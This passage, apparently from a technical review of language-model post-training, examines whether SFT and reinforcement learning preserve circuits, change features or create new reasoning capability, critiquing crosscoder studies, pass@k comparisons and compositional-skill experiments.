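The other five rules covered separate parts of the attention calculation, users challenging a correct answer, reasoning before answering, and models available only through an API. Gupta and colleagues kept the rules in their own log, which has no external timestamps.

Most of these failures weaken the account of where the change is more than they weaken the finding that attention in the middle layers carries much of it. The reader heads matter less than the circuit's description suggests. In Tülu 3, changing their attention alone did not affect how strongly the model followed hints.

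### Does reinforcement learning preserve circuits better?

If post-training mostly reuses existing circuits, methods that disturb those circuits less should cause less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on this point. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that here rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty.

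To find the circuit for these questions, the researchers learned a number between 0 and 1 for each attention head. This number controls how much of the head's output is replaced with its output on an altered question. They trained the numbers to change the model's answer with as few replacements as possible, which selects the heads that matter for the answer. They repeated the search for each model.

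| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Starting model's circuit heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 | 51.6% | 100% |
| After SFT | About 265 | 46.0% | 52% |
| After Dr. GRPO | About 296 | 51.4% | 68% |

The circuit covers half of all heads, so considerable overlap would occur by chance. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the starting circuit on average, and a random 296 would include 51%. The SFT model's 52% is therefore only six points above chance, and the reinforcement learning model's 68% is about 17 points above. Separate searches on the same model could also select somewhat different heads, which would lower both figures even if the model had not changed.

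"Preserves" is also an odd word for a method that starts from the SFT model. If SFT had already removed heads from the circuit, reinforcement learning must have restored some of them. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do suggest that continued training can restore parts of a circuit, and in one run the share of heads kept rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second pass. But their plot of that run shows both methods starting from the full original circuit, which is hard to reconcile with running reinforcement learning after SFT.

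Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a larger divergence went with more forgetting. The two results don't directly conflict, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. The Rojas Nunez result comes from one small model and one task, and SFT learned that task faster, so some of the difference could come from how much each model had learned.

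### Comparing features with crosscoders

A circuit analysis shows which parts of a network matter but not what they represent. Sparse autoencoders help with this by breaking activations into features, but features found separately in two models have no natural correspondence. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to solve this problem. It reads the activations of two models on the same text, converts them into one shared list of feature strengths, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list:

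$$f=\text{ReLU}\left(W^{(1)}_{\text{enc}}a^{(1)}+W^{(2)}_{\text{enc}}a^{(2)}+b\right),\qquad \hat a^{(i)}=W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}f+b^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ are the two models' activations, $f$ is the list of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature $k$ has one output vector per model, $d_k^{(1)}$ and $d_k^{(2)}$, which is what the feature adds to that model's reconstruction. Training minimises

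$$\sum_i\left\|a^{(i)}-\hat a^{(i)}\right\|^2+\beta\sum_k f_k\left(\left\|d_k^{(1)}\right\|+\left\|d_k^{(2)}\right\|\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, discourages features from activating, so the crosscoder uses only a few features for each text.

Each feature has one vector in the base model and one in the trained model, and their relative lengths show whether the feature is shared or specific to one model. If the vector has length 0.3 in the base model and 0.9 in the trained model, the trained model's share of the total length is 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.75. A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means that it is specific to the trained model.

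#### SFT and GRPO from one base model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided the main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' comparison by training both the SFT and GRPO versions themselves. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Base and for Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 maths problems for both methods. GRPO rewarded correct final answers and had no KL penalty. The SFT examples were correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

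| Test | Qwen3 4B: base | SFT | GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B: base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
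| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Both methods improved the models at maths, and GRPO improved them more. On the five tests outside maths, SFT usually lowered the scores, while GRPO raised all but one. The largest gain outside maths was 30 points, by the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. Its base model scored 20.1%, which is what guessing would give on a test with five options. The other base model scored 77.6%, and GRPO did not improve it. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

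Most of the features in both crosscoders had shares near 0.5, so the trained models still used most of the base model's features. After SFT, however, many features had shares above 0.8, with some close to 1, while others belonged almost entirely to the base model. After GRPO, few features had shares near either extreme. A crosscoder that covered all three models showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

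Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder at each of five points during training and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Many features on the first SFT list stayed on the later ones, whereas successive GRPO lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training. They conclude that SFT quickly forms a fixed set of new features and that reinforcement learning keeps revising a smaller set.

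This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. As they point out elsewhere, separately trained crosscoders can learn different sets of features, and each of these points had its own crosscoder. Large changes would appear in all the crosscoders, but if GRPO's changes were small, the top 50 could be mostly a matter of chance, and the lists would differ even if the model had stopped changing.

The SFT and GRPO runs also differed in more than the training method. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher and trained on examples from another model, whereas GRPO trained on the model's own responses. A higher learning rate and text unlike the model's own can each increase how many weights change, so either could account for some of the additional features.

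#### Switching features off and on

To look for features that help beyond maths, Shi and colleagues took questions from the five other tests that the base model answered wrongly and the GRPO model answered correctly. They selected the features that were more active in the GRPO model on these questions across all five tests, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. They set these features to zero in the GRPO models, or to a high fixed value in the base models, and ran the same questions again.

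| Test | Features off, GRPO 4B | Features off, GRPO 7B | Features on, base 4B | Features on, base 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA, not used to select features | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
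| PIQA, not used to select features | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy in percentage points. Shi and colleagues conclude that these features control how well the models generalise, and that the base models contain the knowledge they need but don't activate it.

The choice of questions makes these results much less striking. On this set, the base model starts at 0% and the GRPO model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the GRPO model's. OpenBookQA has four options, so an intervention that made the base model guess at random would raise its score by about 25 points, twice the reported gain for the larger model. PIQA has two options, so guessing would add about 50 points, more than either reported gain. Some gains, such as the 55.6 points on SciQ, are well above what guessing would produce. However, Shi and colleagues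 report no test with randomly chosen features and no results for questions the base model already answered correctly. Without these, it is hard to tell whether the intervention improved the model or only disturbed it.

### How feature comparisons go wrong

Whether a model seems to have changed can depend on what researchers compare. In Chopra's SFT experiment, features changed much more than raw activations did, especially in the later layers. At layer 7, feature similarity was still 0.87 after training on logical inference.

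A large component that both models share can hide such differences. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but without the first number they point in opposite directions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten models. High similarity between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that training changed little. Feature similarity can instead exaggerate the change. Chopra's autoencoder was made for the original model, and its features switch on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations could turn a feature on or off.

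Crosscoders can also make features look specific to one model when both models have them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison of a base model with its chat version, using Gemma 2 2B, and traced many of the apparent chat-only features to the crosscoder's L1 penalty.

This can happen because the formula gives the same penalty for one shared feature as for two separate ones. Suppose both models represent an idea in the same way, with strength 1 and an output vector of length 1. The penalty for one shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns two separate ones, it looks as if one feature was gained and another lost between the base model and the chat model.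 The penalty can also shrink a weak output vector to zero, which makes a feature that one model uses only slightly look absent from that model.

BatchTopK, an alternative to the L1 penalty, allows only a fixed number of active features across a batch of text, so splitting an idea in two uses two places instead of one. With this rule, most of the chat-only features in the Gemma comparison were genuine. Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so some of the features they count as specific to SFT may be shared. They also used it for GRPO, so the penalty alone can't explain why SFT had more specific features. However, larger changes in a feature's strength could cause more features to be wrongly counted as specific.

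Crosscoders can make the opposite mistake, missing new features when training has changed little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that a standard crosscoder overlooks rare features that training added because learning frequent features shared by both models improves its reconstruction more. They added a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models, and tested it on models deliberately trained to have narrow quirks, such as a false belief or a secret word. Their version found features that could turn these behaviours up or down, which standard crosscoders had missed. The small number of new features found after GRPO could be partly due to this problem, since reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than SFT does.

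Changing the rule for which features are active can also make features less reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same model and checked whether the 50 most important features reappeared. In Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models Shi and colleagues used, 97% reappeared with an L1 penalty but only 33% with BatchTopK. They tested autoencoders for single models, not crosscoders. If crosscoders behave the same way, replacing the L1 penalty would remove many false differences between models but make the most important features less consistent from one run to the next.

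## Whether training adds capability or brings out what was there

Comparing weights, circuits and features shows how much training changed a model, but a model can change a lot internally and still solve only the problems it could solve before. A better test compares what the model can do before and after training, which requires defining what counts as being able to do something.

### What counts as within reach

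Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce on a limited budget. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while capability creation adds new ones to it. Their framework has four cases:

| The base model | What training has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Already produces the behaviour reliably | Stabilise it | Elicitation |
| Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear in repeated sampling | Make it common | Elicitation |
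| Would have to get through a series of unlikely steps | Get past those steps with search, tools or intermediate feedback | Creation |
| Never produces it | Bring in new information | Creation |

The line between adding a capability and bringing out an existing one depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If it finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts, someone who asks once will almost certainly not get the proof, but a company that can generate a million attempts and check them automatically can find it.

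The training method alone doesn't determine whether training adds a capability or brings out an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions can introduce behaviours the model would never have sampled, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviours more common. Li and Liu's paper provides definitions but no experiments, so it doesn't show which of the two happens.

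### Counting attempts

Researchers usually test reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. In practice, researchers generate $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

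$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@5 is 78%.

Benchmarks average pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, over many problems, so which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them in 2% of attempts, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. At $k=1$ the trained model scores 50% and the base model 2%. At $k=100$ the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores 87%.

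### Counting bits

Another approach measures how much a model has to learn from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this quantity for supervised training on $n$ labelled examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A loss measured in bits is the length of the message needed to tell the right label to someone who already has the model's predictions. Excess description length (EDL) is therefore the extra message length needed because the model was still learning.

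Suppose a model starts with a loss of 1 bit per yes-or-no label and finishes at 0.1 after 1,000 examples. If the loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, the EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits, as expected if the model already had the skill. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 450 bits, which suggests that the model had to learn the skill. Random labels give an EDL near zero because they contain nothing that helps with new examples.

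Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format also produces rapid improvement early in training, separate from any gain in skill. A larger obstacle for RLHF is that the measure needs a correct label for each example, while PPO has only scores for the model's own responses. Nearly all the evidence on reinforcement learning therefore comes from pass@k.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

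In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts with responses, using no reinforcement learning, and got a capable assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

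Lin and colleagues tested this idea later the same year by comparing base and tuned models token by token. At each position in a tuned model's response, they checked which token the base model assigned the highest probability. The tokens matched at most positions, and most mismatches involved stylistic tokens, such as transitions and safety disclaimers.

The comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is, because the base model continues text that the tuned model has already steered in a good direction and never has to recover from its own mistakes. Disagreement at 5% of positions also means that a 200-token answer has ten places where it could take a different course.

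For training on human preferences, the hypothesis still fits much of the evidence. Li and Liu classify many forms of instruction following, formatting and style as behaviours the base model already produces reliably. Wen and colleagues found that PPO raised people's approval of answers while barely changing how many were correct. Pass@k has no direct equivalent here, because most requests have no single right answer, but best-of-$n$ sampling comes close. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-$n$ achieved almost as much as PPO at equal proxy scores, so repeated sampling could already provide most of PPO's gain there.

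### Base models that catch up

The remaining experiments use verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the most influential case that training brings out abilities the base model already has. It compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by GRPO on math problems. The trained models did better when $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. Models trained on code and on visual problems showed the same pattern.

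They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with six algorithms, including PPO, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, with no KL penalty. These are the results on unseen Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500:

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
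| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

PPO more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on both tests and hardly changed pass@256. This is good evidence that PPO brought out abilities the model already had, but it doesn't show that PPO narrows the range of problems a model can solve. GRPO did narrow that range as training went on. PPO might have done so too in a longer run, since the main comparison used the GRPO model after 150 steps and the PPO run was probably about as short.

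The narrowing may be partly due to the small training set. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. Over those steps, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% on the training problems but only to 28.3% on unseen ones, so part of the improvement didn't carry over to new problems.

Even with its sampling temperature raised until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still had a lower pass@$k$ (the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts) at large $k$. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model. Generating 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly.

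The base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 in at least one attempt. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

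By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$ tested. Pass@k can therefore detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve, so finding no expansion after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence that none occurred.

### What a pass at large k shows

Yue and colleagues took up to 1,024 samples per problem on AIME, enough that lucky guesses could raise the scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%.

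They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' success. The coding results support this, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

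Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is less convincing. They generated 16 responses to each of two AIME problems with the trained model, and found that the responses had low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when a few tokens are very unlikely. If a 1,000-token solution has 980 tokens with a probability of 95% each and 20 with a probability of 1% each, its perplexity is only 1.15, but the chance of sampling all 20 unlikely tokens is $10^{-40}$.

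A gain at $k=1$ can matter a great deal even when the base model can already reach the answer. Someone who samples 256 answers still has to recognise the right one, which is practical for a program with tests but not for most questions people ask. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from about one in a million to 36%. A researcher who tested only single steps would call this elicitation, but could reasonably call it creation after testing the whole task.

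### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which of the trained model's choices account for its improvement in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on math problems for 460 steps, without SFT, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

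| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of it. Copying other visible habits did not work. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word about six times per response.

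These results complicate the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for math. The changes were sparse, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but most were not markers of style. In 38 successful solutions to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary words. The replacements also changed the course of everything that followed, nearly doubling the average response length.

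The base and trained models were almost tied at $k=256$, at 61.6% and 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The hybrid reached 67.5%. Choosing between the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the gain came from combining them within a response. The trained model had therefore learned choices that could widen the range of solvable problems, but it had also lost variety, and the two effects cancelled out in its own pass@256. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The hybrid also has to run both models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute.

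Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple form of elicitation that needs no training. They sampled from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which makes likely responses much more likely. This added two to four points on MATH500 across three models but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than favour responses that were already likely under the base model. It could still be elicitation, because a reward can favour correct responses that the base model is unlikely to produce.

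### Strategies that appear late

The best-known argument that training adds capability is *ProRL* (2025), which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than was usual at the time. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps with a variant of GRPO, automatic rewards on varied tasks, a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. *ProRL* reports that the trained model solved some problems on which the starting model failed however many times it was sampled. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

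With an ordinary language model, it is hard to know whether such a success is new, rare or somewhere in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer on a puzzle with known rules. Each rule replaces a string of letters with a single letter, and the goal is to reduce a long string to one letter. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted solution with the right final letter and 0 otherwise.

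Harder problems needed more steps than would fit in the model's 256-token limit, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a". Pretraining included the rules but none of the shortcuts.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, it solved problems at every level within 16 attempts, including the two hardest levels, which its training had left out. Valid shortcuts became more common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single rules at around 12,500. A much shorter run would have shown little beyond improvement at the rules the model already knew.

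Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning improved the model faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, most of which broke the rules. Suppose four of eight responses succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection sampling trains on the two successes that contain the step, which reinforces it, whereas GRPO reduces the step's probability because it is more common among the failures.

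This is a strong case of creation by Li and Liu's definition, but the new strategies still combine rules the model already knew. The pretrained model's failure on the 32 problems also does not prove that it could never solve them, since with no successes in 32,768 attempts, its average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 11,000. The study's experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits is closer to ordinary models. After GRPO training, the model found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024, and some of its shortcuts carried over to a pattern that training had never required.

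### Combining skills

Other experiments test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate operations on strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. For example, if one operation reverses a string and another doubles it, applying both turns "abc" into "cbacba". The model learned to solve pairs it had not seen in training, as well as longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

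Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single operations improved those operations but did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that base models catch up at large $k$ mainly on tasks where they already do well, which leaves reinforcement learning little to add. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of math skills, similarly reports that models trained on separate skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but mostly failed when a problem needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

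*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary math problems by joining two into one, so that the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But these are average accuracies over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the models could already produce the solutions before training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game of reaching a target by combining given numbers. The models learned to handle more numbers and solution structures they had not practised, but some structures remained difficult even when they had no more levels than the ones the models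 had mastered.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did not find that training created a new capability. They used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one or both of two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles: working forwards, which suits puzzles that ask for a result, and working backwards, which suits puzzles that ask for an unknown starting number. They then trained the model with GRPO on longer puzzles for 500 to 1,000 steps.

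| Methods taught in SFT | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned within about 40 steps which one suited each puzzle. Models that could use only one did not learn the other. Reinforcement learning also improved an existing method, raising the backwards-only model from 38.9% to 96.0% on the puzzles that method suited.

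When SFT had included some two-part examples, GRPO extended the model's skill at combining puzzles to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it made no progress. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, whereas this model started with at least three parts and may have succeeded too rarely to earn useful rewards.

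### Getting past the first success

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if every response fails, so a small change that produces the first success can have a large effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) selects problems near the limit of what a model can solve and gives the model a little help from a teacher on some of them. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training with verifiable rewards. The teacher adds information from outside the model, so the result is not evidence that reward alone expands what a model can solve.

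Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, changed what the model sees instead. They trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with a short SFT stage followed by GRPO. One version saw the starting board and its own past moves, while the other saw the current board. These are the pass@128 scores before and after GRPO:

| Puzzle | Past moves | Current board |
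|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98% → 97% | 100% → 98% |
| Sokoban | 22% → 4% | 28% → 81% |
| Futoshiki | 5% → 7% | 11% → 85% |
| Sokoban, harder than in training | 1% → 0% | 3% → 37% |
| Futoshiki, harder than in training | 0% → 0% | 0% → 53% |

After training with the same algorithm, one version could solve more problems than before, while the other could solve no more, or even fewer. However, the researchers did not let either version write out its reasoning. A model that can reason in writing could keep track of the board on its own, so the poor results for past moves may have little bearing on ordinary reasoning models.

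Foster and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy grows at least with the smaller of two quantities: the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises a response's probability, and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the second quantity is about 22,000. This limit explains why discovery can take many samples, but a task with useful intermediate steps may be far easier than the worst case.

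*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, concludes that the effect depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning mostly improves selection on tasks the model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. That would explain much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues tested problems on which the base model's pass@256 was high, while Abdulsalam and colleagues designed problems the base model could hardly solve.

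### Short experiments and long training runs

Most of these experiments are far smaller than current training runs at AI companies. In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divide their compute. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are projections.

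He also compares the two stages for individual models:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Reflection AI's Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

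The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is Lambert's estimate. Reinforcement learning's share of the computation is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently.

The difference in sampling is even larger. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run generated about 460,000 responses, while Beam's training generated more than 100 million. A useful behaviour that appears once in a million responses would probably never occur in the shorter run, but it would occur about 100 times in the longer one, where training could reinforce it. The late shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' puzzle show that new strategies can take a long time to appear. But more training steps made Yue and colleagues' model solve fewer problems at large $k$, so length alone is not enough. *ProRL* used more varied tasks as well as more steps. Large companies now train on about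 a million environments, by Lambert's estimate, and many of these let the model use tools and respond to what happens. Li and Liu expect training to create new capabilities mainly under such conditions.

Developers now often add worked reasoning to the data before reinforcement learning begins, and Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with little ability to reason step by step still exists. Comparing a trained model with a checkpoint that has already seen this data can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it can't show what ordinary pretraining alone would have made possible. When a trained model solves an open problem in mathematics, the proof shows what the finished system can do. To attribute that ability to reinforcement learning, researchers would also need to give the earlier checkpoint the same tools and a comparable number of attempts.
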